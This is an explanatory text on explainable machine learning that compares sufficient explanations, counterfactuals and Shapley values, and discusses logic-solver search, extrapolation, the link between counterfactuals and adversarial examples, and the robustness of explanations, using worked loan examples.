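The log-odds are 2.53, so the model predicts that the listener is young, with a probability of 0.93. (The paper gives 2.56 because it rounds the logarithms before adding them.) The last column shows how far the score would fall if the listener's taste for that station were reversed. For station 3 it is zero, because liking that station already counts against being young.

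To find the smallest sufficient explanation, we stop fixing the facts that could cause the smallest falls, as long as the total possible fall stays below 2.53. Station 3 adds nothing to the total and station 4 adds 2.49, so neither needs to be fixed. No longer fixing station 2 as well would take the total far past the limit. Liking station 1 and disliking station 2 are therefore enough to guarantee the guess.

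The same column contains the counterfactuals. Reversing the listener's taste for station 1 or station 2 alone would change the guess to "older". Station 4 gives a semi-factual, because the model would still have guessed "young" if the listener had liked it, though with a probability of only 0.51.

Marques-Silva and colleagues also give an algorithm that lists every sufficient explanation that has no unnecessary members, and guarantees a short wait between one explanation and the next. They ran it on 94,174 cases from 37 datasets, stopping at a million explanations for any one case. No case took more than 12 seconds. An earlier method, which first translates the classifier into a decision diagram, could do this for only 9 of the 37 classifiers within two hours and the available memory.

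The average case had more than 29,000 sufficient explanations, so the speed is of little use to someone who wants a single reason. The team used the full lists to check whether faster approximate methods picked the features that appear most often. In more than 2,000 cases, the explanations from one such method, Anchor, contained none of these features. The team takes this as a sign that those explanations are less trustworthy, but it calls the measure a heuristic. A set of uncommon features can still guarantee a decision.

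*A Symbolic Approach for Counterfactual Explanations* (Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues, 2022) translated artificial naive Bayes models into logical formulas and used a general-purpose solver to list every set of changes that would alter the decision and contained no unnecessary change. With 25 yes-or-no features, a case had 364 such sets on average. Listing them took under two minutes, but encoding the classifier as a formula took about 91 hours. Naive Bayes doesn't need this encoding, because a counterfactual is also a set of differences whose total passes a threshold. The algorithm for listing sufficient explanations can therefore list counterfactuals too, starting from 25 subtractions. The logical method is more useful for decision trees and the few kinds of neural network that can be translated into formulas, where the effects of separate changes don't necessarily add up.

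## Interacting and redundant features: where single changes give wrong answers

In Boolean logic, "1 OR 1" equals 1 because an OR expression is 1 whenever at least one of its values is 1. If you hide either value, the result is still 1 because the other value is 1. Štrumbelj and Kononenko use this example to show how an explanation method that hides one feature at a time can fail. Such a method would attribute no effect to either value, even though the two values alone determine the result.

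Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has defaulted before or who owes more than £20,000, and an applicant meets both conditions. Removing the default from her form doesn't change the decision, and neither does lowering her debt to £20,000. An explainer who tests only single changes will tell her that neither fact mattered, when together they are the whole reason for the refusal. In an additive model, each change would at least have moved her score, but here neither has any effect unless she makes the other too.

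### A Boolean problem with a blind spot

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko used an artificial problem with four features, A1 to A4, each either 0 or 1. The class is 1 when A1 is 1 and A2 equals A3, and A4 has no effect. Suppose a classifier has learned this rule perfectly and all 16 possible inputs are equally common.

For the input (1,1,1,0) the classifier returns 1. Changing A1 to 0 makes it return 0, so the average with A1 hidden is 0.5 and the prediction difference is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A2 and A3 also get 0.5, because changing either one makes them unequal. A4 gets 0. This is a good explanation because only the three features that matter get a nonzero score.

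The 16 inputs fall into four groups of four.

| Inputs | Output | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 = 1, A2 and A3 equal | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| A1 = 1, A2 and A3 different | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| A1 = 0, A2 and A3 equal | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A1 = 0, A2 and A3 different | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last group every feature gets zero. In (0,0,1,0), for example, changing A1 to 1 leaves the output at 0 because A2 and A3 still differ, and making A2 and A3 equal leaves it at 0 because A1 is still 0. Getting an output of 1 requires changing both A1 and either A2 or A3.

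This is a problem for greedy searches, because all four single changes from (0,0,1,0) leave the output at 0 and so give no basis for choosing a first step. With four features, a random first step will probably work, since changing A1, A2 or A3 leaves the input one change away from the other class. But if the classifier had 50 features and 47 were irrelevant, most first steps would bring the input no closer to the other class. Testing every pair of features would take 1,225 queries and would be certain to find the answer. If the change needed three features, there would be 19,600 sets to test, and if it needed ten, more than ten billion.

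### Shapley values

Štrumbelj and Kononenko address this by hiding the features in every possible combination. For a set of features S, let Δ(S) be the average prediction when only the values of the features in S are known, minus the average prediction when no values are known.

With both values hidden and all possible values weighted equally, "something OR something" equals 1 in three of the four cases, so the average is 3/4. Once either value is known to be 1, the result must be 1. Δ is therefore 1/4 for the first value alone, for the second alone and for both together. If the values are revealed one at a time, the first one revealed raises the average by 1/4 and the other adds nothing. Each value comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each gets an average of 1/8.

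Štrumbelj and Kononenko get the same figure by measuring the interaction. The separate contributions add up to 1/2, but the joint contribution is 1/4, so the interaction is −1/4. They split this equally between the two values, so each contributes 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.

In general, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] · ( Δ(S ∪ {i}) − Δ(S) )

where n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and s is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which the features in S, and no others, come before i.

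This is the Shapley value, which SHAP estimates. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a payoff among the players of a cooperative game, and it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the whole payoff.
- Two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- A player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- If two games are combined, each player's share is the sum of the shares from the separate games.

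For the input (0,0,1,0), the Shapley values are −1/6 for A1, −1/24 for A2, −1/24 for A3 and zero for A4. They add up to −1/4, the difference between the output of 0 and the average output of 1/4. A1 has the largest effect because learning that it is 0 settles the output unless A2 and A3 are both already known. A2 changes the average only when it is learned after A3 and before A1, which happens in one order out of six.

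Exact calculation is impractical with many features, because thirty features have more than a billion subsets and each subset requires an average over all the hidden values. Štrumbelj and Kononenko therefore estimate the contributions by sampling. They draw a random order of the features and a random input, then construct two test inputs. In both, the features before i take their values from the case being explained, and those after i take theirs from the random input. Feature i has its real value in one test input and its random value in the other. The difference between the classifier's two outputs is one sample, and the average of many samples approaches the Shapley value. In the OR example, a sample is 1 if i comes first (probability 1/2) and both random values are 0 (probability 1/4), and 0 otherwise, so the average is again 1/8.

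In the worst case, about 65,000 samples per feature are enough for 99% of the estimates to fall within 0.01 of the true value, however many features there are. Real models usually need far fewer. Štrumbelj and Kononenko found that about a thousand samples gave fairly small errors and that more than 10,000 put every estimate very close to the exact value. Most explanations took less than a minute on a laptop of the time. But the method was too slow for a heart-rhythm dataset with 279 features, where explaining one prediction of a boosted naive Bayes model took over an hour.

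### The case against Shapley values

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue that Shapley values can rank a feature that has nothing to do with a decision above the features that produced it. One of their examples has four yes-or-no features, which can be pictured as an alarm's mute button and three sensors. The alarm sounds if the mute button is off and exactly one sensor has been triggered. In this case, the button is off but no sensor has been triggered, so the alarm is silent.

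The three quiet sensors are a sufficient explanation for the alarm's silence, because they guarantee it whether or not anyone presses mute. Triggering any one of them would make the alarm sound, while pressing mute would change nothing. Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient explanation that has no unnecessary members. By this definition, the sensors are relevant and the mute button is irrelevant. But the mute button has the largest Shapley value of the four, at +0.172, compared with −0.120 for each sensor.

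An exhaustive check covered every possible rule for four yes-or-no features, except the two that always give the same answer. In 62% of these 65,534 rules, an irrelevant feature had a larger Shapley value, ignoring signs, than a relevant one for at least one input. This happened for 10% of all inputs, and an irrelevant feature had the largest value for only 0.16%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings exist for any number of yes-or-no features.

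To check whether misrankings also occur in more realistic classifiers, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) examined two published decision trees in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*. They found misrankings for 151 of 768 inputs (19.7%) in a medical tree and 82 of 486 (16.8%) in one that judges whether fruit is ripe. In five decision diagrams they built from public datasets, the rate ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%. These models are still small, and the rates treat every possible input as equally likely, so they don't show how often a doctor would encounter the problem.

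Another reply is that the two sides measure different things. With nothing known, the chance that the alarm sounds is 3 in 16. Learning that the mute button is off doubles it to 3 in 8. The button's score is correctly positive, because its position counted against silence. A case from the medical tree looks similar. The patient had no petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin), and this irrelevant fact scored −0.143, while the relevant absence of vomiting scored only 0.045. For other patients, petechiae alone guarantee the same diagnosis, so their absence was evidence against a diagnosis that the tree made anyway.

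Marques-Silva and Huang reject the defence based on signs, because the mute button plays no part in keeping the alarm silent or making it sound. Differences in sign also can't explain all the misranked inputs they counted, because in about 11% of them an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one with the same sign.

Huang and Marques-Silva also describe a classifier with three features and several numbered classes. The class is 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When that feature is 0, the class is 0, 2, 5 or 8, depending on the other two. For the input (1,2,2), the first feature guarantees the prediction by itself, but its Shapley value is zero, while the other two features get 1/6 and −1/2. Huang and Marques-Silva say they can't imagine an interpretation of these scores that wouldn't mislead people.

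The scores in this example are averages of the class numbers, which tre


 class 8 as eight times class 1. That makes sense if the classifier predicts a quantity, but if the numbers are only labels, renumbering the classes would change the explanation. *On Correcting SHAP Scores* (2024) argues that the failures come from the choice of what to average and that Shapley's formula is sound. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) instead uses a similarity score, which is 1 if a prediction matches the one being explained and 0 if it doesn't. With that score, the first feature gets 1/2 and the other two get zero.

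The similarity score doesn't fix the alarm example, because the alarm's output is already 0 or 1 and the score only reverses the signs. A stricter definition would fix it by giving a set of features a value of 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. Each sensor then gets 1/3 and the mute button gets zero. But a set that makes the prediction 99% certain has the same value as one that gives no information about it. *The Explanation Game* (2025) proposes a new logic-based definition intended to remove all the reported failures, and *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which is mainly about database queries, suggests further measures derived from the Shapley value.

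Using conditional instead of plain frequencies to hide features would not improve the explanation of the alarm either. The two versions agree when the features are independent (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026), and they are independent here because all 16 inputs are equally likely.

Much of the argument is about what "no influence" means. Shapley's third condition gives zero to a player who adds nothing to any group, but the mute button adds something to some groups. Štrumbelj and Kononenko say more loosely that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. A reader would naturally take "the prediction" to mean the one being explained, and the alarm example shows that the claim is then false. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, still regard the use of Shapley values in explanations as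 a provable example of a lack of rigour.

### What would change the outcome and what guarantees it

Here are the sufficient explanations and the counterfactuals for the examples so far, leaving out any set with an unnecessary member.

| Case | Sets that guarantee the output | Sets that can change it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 OR 1 | {first}, {second} | {first, second} |
| (0,0,1,0) in the Boolean problem | {A1}, {A2, A3} | {A1, A2}, {A1, A3} |
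| the silent alarm | {all three sensors} | {sensor 1}, {sensor 2}, {sensor 3} |

You can work out either column from the other. A change can succeed only if it alters at least one member of every set that guarantees the output, because any set left untouched would still guarantee it. For (0,0,1,0), that means changing A1 and at least one of A2 and A3. Likewise, a set guarantees the output only if it includes at least one member of every set that could change the output. Logicians call this hitting-set duality.

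A feature is necessary if it appears in every set of features that guarantees the output, or equivalently, if changing it alone can alter the decision. Testing single changes therefore finds exactly the necessary features. It finds all three sensors in the alarm example but nothing for "1 OR 1" or (0,0,1,0), where no feature is necessary.

The two kinds of explanation also suit different people. The applicant with an old default and a large debt needs the counterfactual, because she has to know that fixing one problem won't be enough. If a court later ruled that the bank could not use old defaults, the bank would want to know that the debt is sufficient by itself, so the refusal would stand.

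### Exact search with logic solvers

For some classifiers, a program can find all of these sets by treating the decision as a contradiction. In the Boolean problem, the classifier returns 1 exactly when three statements are true:

- A1 is 1.
- A2 is 1 or A3 is 0.
- A2 is 0 or A3 is 1.

The input (0,0,1,0) adds four facts: A1 is 0, A2 is 0, A3 is 1 and A4 is 0. These facts contradict the statements, because the classifier returned 0. The solver keeps the statements fixed and withdraws facts until the contradiction disappears. Withdrawing "A1 is 0" alone isn't enough, because A2 and A3 still violate the second statement. Withdrawing it together with either "A2 is 0" or "A3 is 1" works. Each of these pairs is a minimal correction subset, a set of withdrawals with no unnecessary member. Boumazouza and colleagues prove that these subsets are exactly the counterfactuals.

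The solver can also look for sufficient explanations, which are the smallest groups of facts that contradict the statements by themselves. The two here are "A1 is 0" alone and "A2 is 0" together with "A3 is 1". *ASTERYX* (Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues, 2021) obtains both kinds of explanation from the same encoding.

A complete search of this kind guarantees that every answer changes the decision and contains no unnecessary changes, and that the list includes every such answer. An answer with no unnecessary changes can still make more changes than another. For the same decision, one counterfactual might change a single feature and another might change three others, and both would be on the list.

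The guarantee also depends on the encoding. Decision trees test conditions such as "income is above £30,000" and "income is above £40,000", and an encoding may treat these as separate yes-or-no features. Unless the encoding also includes the rule that anyone above £40,000 is above £30,000, the solver can propose an income that is above £40,000 but not above £30,000. When critics said that the explanation software PyXAI returned wrong explanations, CRIL, the French laboratory that produces it, replied that the errors don't occur when the software takes these relationships into account.

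Translating the classifier into logic is the main limit on scale. For the artificial naive Bayes models that Boumazouza and colleagues tested, the translation took about 0.03 seconds with 10 features, four minutes with 20 and seven minutes with 22. With 25 features it took days, and the formula had almost 685,000 clauses. Each classifier needs translating only once, but many real classifiers have far more than 25 features.

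Bertossi (2020), in *An ASP-Based Approach to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification*, avoids the translation. He uses answer-set programming, in which the user writes rules describing what counts as a solution and a solver finds the solutions. His rules change one value at a time until the classifier stops returning the unwanted class. The program calls the classifier whenever it needs a prediction, so black-box access is enough. An extra rule keeps only the solutions that change the fewest features.

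From the results, Bertossi also gives each feature a score called responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest counterfactual that includes the feature, counting only counterfactuals with no unnecessary changes. In the alarm example, each sensor scores 1 and the mute button scores zero. For (0,0,1,0), A1, A2 and A3 each score 1/2 and A4 scores zero. An irrelevant feature always scores zero, but the scores don't show that every counterfactual for (0,0,1,0) includes A1.

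A solver with access to the classifier's rules can rule out many combinations of changes at once, but a solver with only black-box access has to query each combination separately. Proving that no change to one or two of 50 yes-or-no features would alter a decision therefore takes 1,275 queries.

For black boxes, *ASTERYX* trains a random forest to imitate the classifier near the case being explained, and then encodes the forest. In one example, the classifier is a neural network that uses 16 votes to predict whether a member of the US Congress is a Republican or a Democrat. The forest has three decision trees, and for one member all three give "Democrat". No single vote switches more than one tree, so testing votes one at a time would suggest that none of them matters. Working through the trees gives four pairs of votes that would change the forest's answer, including the votes on aid to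 El Salvador and on a freeze in doctors' fees.

That forest agreed with the neural network on about 92% of cases near this one and about 95% in general. The solver's guarantees apply only to the forest. As with additive approximations, querying the network can confirm that one of the four pairs works, but not that changing a single vote would have been too little.

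## Unrealistic inputs and unstable answers

Changing some features and leaving the others alone will eventually produce a query about a person who could not exist. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Testing the importance of pregnancy by changing it at random means querying the model about pregnant men as often as about pregnant women. Lemaire and colleagues had the same problem in their churn study when they raised a customer's total charges without increasing the customer's time with the company.

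A classifier returns predictions for unrealistic inputs just as it does for any others, but there are no real outcomes to check those predictions against. Predicting for inputs unlike the training data is called extrapolation.

### Predictions where there are no data

Suppose half of a bank's past borrowers had high incomes and high monthly spending, and all of them repaid. The other half had low incomes and low spending, and all of them defaulted. The bank trains a random forest of 100 trees. Income and spending separate the two groups equally well, and 50 trees happen to split on income and the other 50 on spending.

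| Income | Spending | Trees that predict repayment | Probability of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | 100 | 1.0 |
| low | low | 0 | 0.0 |
| high | low | 50 | 0.5 |
| low | high | 50 | 0.5 |

For a borrower with a high income and high spending, changing only her spending lowers the prediction by 0.5, as much as changing only her income. An explainer would correctly conclude that the forest relies equally on both. But changing her spending would have no effect on a forest that split only on income, even though the two forests' predictions differ only for kinds of borrowers the bank has never had.

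Hooker and Mentch studied this problem with artificial data, so they knew each feature's true effect. Their outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 had a weight of 1, feature 6 had no effect, and features 7 to 10 had weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The features were independent, except that in some runs features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9. The researchers generated 2,000 cases, trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear regression, and repeated this 50 times.

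They then measured each feature's importance by permutation, shuffling its values among the cases and recording how much the model's error grew. Shuffling draws replacement values in the same way as hiding a feature with plain frequencies. When all the features were independent, the three kinds of model ranked them correctly. When features 1 and 2 were correlated, the forests and networks ranked them above features 3, 4 and 5, which had the same weight, and often above feature 9, which had a larger one. The linear regressions still ranked them correctly. In a variant of the experiment, more data reduced the ranking error, but at high correlations it persisted even with 5,000 cases.

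A simpler experiment, in which the outcome depended on only one of two strongly correlated features, showed why. Where there were plenty of cases, a random forest's predictions followed that feature and ignored the other. Where one feature was high and the other low, there were no cases, so each tree predicted the average of some cases from one side or the other. The predictions there changed with both features, so the irrelevant one seemed to matter. Neural networks trained on fresh samples of the same data had a different problem, as their predictions agreed where there were cases but diverged where there were none.

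*Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021) is the final version of this work, and according to its subtitle, variable importance "requires at least one more model". One can, for instance, retrain the model without the feature or draw replacement values that fit the other features. These alternatives agreed in the simulation. On real data about hourly bicycle hire, the usual permutation measure ranked temperature as important, while shuffling and retraining ranked it low. However, the alternatives also give low scores to correlated features, such as income and income tax, which can hide what a particular model uses.

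The problem may be more consistent for random forests than for neural networks. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) repeats a test case from this work and finds that correlation between the two features raised their permutation importance for random forests but hardly changed it for neural networks.

Hooker and Mentch suspected that counterfactual explanations have similar problems, but did not test this. There is reason to expect the problems to be worse, because a permutation measure averages over many inputs, including many ordinary ones. A counterfactual search returns the closest input that changes the class, and that input may lie in a region with no data.

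### Counterfactuals cut off from real cases

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, proposed a way to detect some unrealistic counterfactuals. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case with the same predicted class, without crossing a decision boundary. For a bank's loan classifier, an unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region of approved inputs that contains no borrower from the training data who repaid.

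Nobody can query every point on a path, so Laugel and colleagues use a chain of points instead. Each point must be within a small distance ε of the next, and the classifier must put all of them in the same class.

The test first finds the training case nearest to the case being explained that the classifier correctly puts in the other class. The distance between the two cases sets the radius of a ball around the case being explained. The test draws many random inputs from this ball and keeps those that the classifier puts in the other class. A clustering algorithm then links points that are within ε of each other. Any point in the same cluster as the training case is justified. For the remaining clusters, the test draws more points from successive shells farther out and tries to link each cluster to other correctly classified training cases. A cluster that stops growing before it reaches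 one is unjustified.

| Data | Classifier | Cases with an unjustified counterfactual nearby | Average share of nearby counterfactuals that were unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
| half-moons (artificial) | random forest | 37% | 7.0% |
| Boston house prices | support vector machine | 29% | 6.1% |
| Boston house prices | random forest | 63% | 16.0% |
| criminal reoffending | random forest | 81% | 26.6% |

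On data about iris flowers, 41% of cases had an unjustified counterfactual nearby. (The average share given for iris, 0.05%, is too low to fit the next experiment, which used iris cases where the share was at least 25%.)

These shares are for counterfactuals drawn at random, and a search method might land on islands more or less often. Laugel and colleagues therefore ran three search methods on the cases in which at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. One of them, Growing Spheres, searches further and further from the original case until the class changes. It gave unjustified answers for 37% of the iris cases and 33% of the half-moons cases, but for only 6% of the reoffending cases and between 7% and 16% of the housing cases. On the housing and reoffending data, all three methods did better than a random draw. LORE, which tries to change as few features as possible,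 gave no unjustified answers on the housing data and 2% on the reoffending data. The experiment shows that these methods can land on islands, but the high rates in the table overstate how often they do.

An unjustified counterfactual is still valid. Justification also does not guarantee that a counterfactual is realistic. For example, logistic regression has no unjustified counterfactuals, because all the inputs it would approve lie on one side of a flat boundary and form a single connected region. A counterfactual describing an 18-year-old with twenty years in the same job would therefore count as justified.

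### The same search, used to attack a classifier

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier go wrong, usually by changing a real input too slightly for people to notice. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) mentions a turtle that an image classifier took for a rifle. Attackers can find such inputs by minimising the same two-term objective that Wachter and colleagues use to find counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name".

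Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the two searches give the same answer. Suppose the score is linear, f(x) = w·x + b, where w lists the weight of each feature, and distance is Euclidean. With suitable settings, the method of Wachter and colleagues and two well-known attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, all change the input by

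δ = (s − f(x)) / ‖w‖² · w

where s is the target score and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This is the shortest step to the boundary, and it meets the boundary at a right angle.

For the refused applicant with log-odds of −0.85, the weights are 0.06 for each £1,000 of income and −0.10 for each £1,000 of the loan. The formula gives 0.85/0.0136 = 62.5, so her income rises by 62.5 × 0.06 = 3.75 thousand pounds and the loan falls by 6.25 thousand. She would earn £33,750 and borrow £5,750, the same counterfactual that straight-line distance in pounds produced earlier. An attacker using DeepFool on the bank's model would also arrive at this application.

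Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared the methods on neural networks trained on real data about incomes and about defendants. For each case they ranked the features by how an attack changed them, did the same for a counterfactual method, and correlated the two rankings. When both methods followed the gradient, or both used a learned model of realistic data, the average correlation was between 0.92 and 1.00. When one followed the gradient and the other used a learned model, it was between 0.63 and 0.74. Whether a method restricts itself to realistic inputs therefore made more difference than whether its inventors meant it for explanation or attack. (The researchers let every feature change, including ones that a lender would normally hold fixed.)

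Browne and Swift (2020) argue in *Semantics and explanation* that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. People find counterfactuals informative and adversarial examples baffling, they say, because a change in income means something to a person and a change in the brightness of 300 pixels does not. Freiesleben replies that researchers also construct adversarial examples for loan data, where every feature has a meaning. In his example, an applicant gets a loan by claiming to have two more pets than she really has.

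Freiesleben thinks the essential difference between counterfactuals and adversarial examples is that an adversarial example must be misclassified. He imagines a classifier of handwritten digits that is always right. One can still search for counterfactuals, and might find that a certain 3 would have to become a particular 9 for the answer to change. But there are no adversarial examples, because no input is misclassified. He adds that a counterfactual should be as close as possible to the original, while an attacker can accept any input that is close enough. If an explanation changes an applicant's sex as well as her income when changing her sex was not needed, she may wrongly conclude that her sex affected the decision.

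His account also explains why the same search tends to find the model's errors when the inputs are images. Realistic pictures are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels, and pictures from different classes are usually far apart. The nearest input with a different class is therefore likely to be one the model has learned nothing about. Tables of loan data have fewer features and simpler relationships between them, and counterfactual methods are usually designed to change only a few features.

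Misclassification is a clear criterion for digits, because people can look at the image and agree on the answer. It is harder to apply to a hypothetical loan applicant. The bank can confirm that its classifier would approve a £5,750 loan for someone earning £33,750, but it can't observe whether that person would repay. Freiesleben accepts that some inputs have no true class. For those inputs, neither the search objective nor rerunning the classifier can show whether the search has found a reason for the decision or a mistake in the model.

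### Should explanations be realistic?

One remedy is to keep the search close to realistic inputs, as NICE and CCHVAE do. Laugel and colleagues recommend using the training cases where possible. They argue that an explanation unrelated to any existing medical case would be useless, and perhaps dangerous, to a doctor using a diagnostic tool. Unrealistic advice would also be useless to a loan applicant, who couldn't follow it.

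The opposing argument is that limiting the search to realistic inputs can hide what the model does. In the example with 100 trees, a realistic counterfactual for a refused applicant raises both her income and her spending, because the bank's records contain nobody with only one of them high. A forest that used only income would give the same answer, so the explanation can't show that half of the trees split on spending. That difference would matter if the bank started to attract thrifty people with high incomes, and an auditor could have found it in advance only by testing an input that looked unrealistic at the time.

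A careful explainer could run both kinds of search and label the results. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) instead looks for a single criterion. It defines a faithful counterfactual as one consistent with what the model has learned about the data, and ranks faithfulness above plausibility. Faithful counterfactuals will also be plausible if the model has learned what approved applicants look like, but will look odd if it has learned something odd, which is useful to know.

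To measure this, the paper uses an idea from energy-based models, which assign low energy to inputs that are typical according to the model. It defines energy as the negative of the classifier's score for the target class, before that score is converted to a probability. Inputs with high scores for "approve" therefore have low energy and count as typical of approved applicants, according to the classifier.

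Many classifiers learn only to separate classes. If a logistic regression adds 0.06 to an applicant's score for every £1,000 of income, the score keeps rising with income, so by this measure its most typical approved applicant would have the largest income that the search allows. That explanation is faithful to the regression, but a refused applicant would learn little from it. Explanations can be both faithful and plausible only to the extent that the model has learned what realistic cases look like. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) therefore changes how developers train the model, with the aim of making its own explanations plausible and actionable.

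Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, ask for both at once. For an image classifier, they consider a counterfactual faithful if it meets three conditions:

- The changed image is realistic.
- Realistic images very close to it also receive the new class.
- The change points straight across the nearby decision boundary, at close to a right angle.

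The condition about nearby images rules out a change that works only because it lands in a tiny, isolated region of the target class. The condition about direction ensures that the change follows what the model responds to most strongly, but by itself it would allow adversarial examples, since DeepFool's step on a linear model meets it perfectly. It also suits loan data badly. "If your income had been £45,000, we would have approved the loan" is true of the classifier and easy to understand, but it fails the condition. When our applicant changes only her income, the cosine of the angle between her change and the shortest route to the boundary is 0.51, where 1 would be perfect alignment. That number also depends on the units, so measuring income in pence would change it even though the explanation stayed the same.

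Bender and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check the three conditions directly for images, because the set of realistic images is unknown. As one substitute, they train a separate classifier to imitate the original and measure how often a counterfactual that changes the original's decision also changes the imitator's. On artificial images of squares, the average rate was 33% for the method DiME, 41% for FastDiME, 58% for ACE, 84% for the team's own method and 93% for SCE. On celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair, single runs of DiME and ACE gave rates of 20% and 33%.

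A change that fools only one network probably depends on that network's quirks, so a low rate of transfer to other networks is a bad sign. A high rate is less conclusive because, as Bender and colleagues point out, a meaningless pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data would also pass this check. They give more weight to whether people can use the counterfactuals to correct a classifier's mistakes.

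### Retraining and equally accurate models

Those rates also show that a counterfactual for one model can easily fail for another trained to behave like it. A loan applicant may face the same problem if she takes a year to raise her income and the bank retrains its classifier in the meantime. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that standard counterfactuals are fragile even when two models differ only in the randomness of their training.

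Equally accurate models can disagree because more than one model can fit the same data. Suppose the bank with 100 trees used a single tree instead. One training run might produce a tree that splits on income, and the next a tree that splits on spending. Both classify every past borrower correctly. "Earn more" is a valid explanation for the income tree, but earning more wouldn't change the spending tree's decision. Changing both income and spending would change either tree's decision, so in this case the realistic counterfactual is also the more stable one.

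Minimality also makes counterfactuals fragile. The smallest change that alters a decision ends just past the boundary, so a small shift of the boundary can undo it. Suppose retraining changes our refused applicant's log-odds by a normally distributed random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10. Her original boundary was at £44,167. These are her chances of approval with the new model.

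| Income she aims for | Rise from £30,000 | Chance that the retrained model approves her |
|---|---|---|
| £44,167 | £14,167 | 50% |
| £45,000 | £15,000 | 69% |
| £46,900 | £16,900 | 95% |
| £48,000 | £18,000 | 99% |

To raise her chance from even to 95%, she would need an extra £2,700 a year, which makes the rise 19% larger than the smallest change. Going from 95% to 99% would take another £1,100. If the standard deviation were 0.50 instead of 0.10, she would need a rise of about £27,900 to have a 95% chance. The extra rise needed for a stable answer therefore depends heavily on how much models change when the bank retrains them.

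Methods for finding robust counterfactuals, which survive such changes, differ mainly in how they estimate whether a counterfactual will survive. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) retrains the model with different samples of data, random starting points or settings, and looks for a nearby, plausible input that at least a chosen fraction of the models put in the target class. Suppose the bank trains five models, and the lowest incomes at which they would approve our applicant are £42,800, £43,900, £44,500, £45,600 and £47,200. The bank tells her she needs an income of £45,600 if four of the five models must agree, or £47,200 if all five must.

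The paper estimates agreement by averaging the models' predicted probabilities, which can give a different result from counting votes. If four models give her a probability of 0.55 and the fifth gives 0.05, four of the five would classify her as approved, but the average is 0.45.

In another approach the survey describes, Jiang and colleagues let each of a model's parameters vary within an interval and use integer programming to find a counterfactual that works for all the resulting models. Our applicant's log-odds are −2.65 plus 0.06 for every £1,000 of income. If the 0.06 could change by up to 5% in either direction, the worst case is 0.057, and she would need an income of £46,500. The guarantee is exact, but it covers only changes of up to 5%, and retraining could change the parameter by more. For random forests, the survey describes a method by Forel and colleagues that gives a probability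 that a counterfactual will remain valid, based on the randomness of retraining.

It is hard to say which approach works best. *Robust to Which Model Change* (2026) argues that published robustness scores are not comparable because each measures robustness to a particular set of future models. The paper tests methods from different families under the same conditions, using four datasets, five neural networks per dataset and eight kinds of model change. It concludes that guarantees for limited parameter changes are weak evidence of robustness to retraining.

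The paper also warns against reading a robustness score without checking how far the counterfactuals are from the original inputs and what share of people receive one (the coverage). A method that answers only 10 out of 100 applicants could score 100% if all ten answers survived retraining, although 90 people would have received nothing. Advising everyone to triple their income would also score well, but the counterfactuals would be far from the applicants' actual incomes.

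### Small differences between applicants

An explanation can also change when the classifier stays the same but the applicant is slightly different. Suppose a bank uses WhatIf, which returns the most similar customer with the other class, and measures distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's MAD and adding up the results. Our applicant earns £30,000 and wants to borrow £12,000, and only two approved customers resemble her. One earns the same as she does and borrowed £3,400, so his distance is 2.150. The other earns £51,550 and borrowed £12,000, at a distance of 2.155. Because the first customer is closer, the bank tells her that it would have approved a loan of £3,400.

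Her colleague earns £30,100 and is otherwise identical. For him, the distances are 2.160 and 2.145, so the bank tells him that he would have got the loan with an income of £51,550. Both explanations are valid for both people, but if they compared letters, they would probably conclude that the bank had judged them by different standards.

The bank could avoid this by giving each of them both options. The survey also describes a method that returns a region of counterfactuals, chosen so that small changes don't invalidate the answer. A range such as "an income of at least £46,900" is easier to aim for than an exact figure. These measures help with accidental instability, but developers can also deliberately build models whose explanations mislead people.

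## A changed prediction is not a changed outcome

A bank can run its classifier to check the statement "if your income had been £45,000, we would have approved the loan". The result doesn't show whether the similar-sounding statement "if your income had been £45,000, you would have repaid the loan" is true, even if the counterfactual is valid, realistic and stable.

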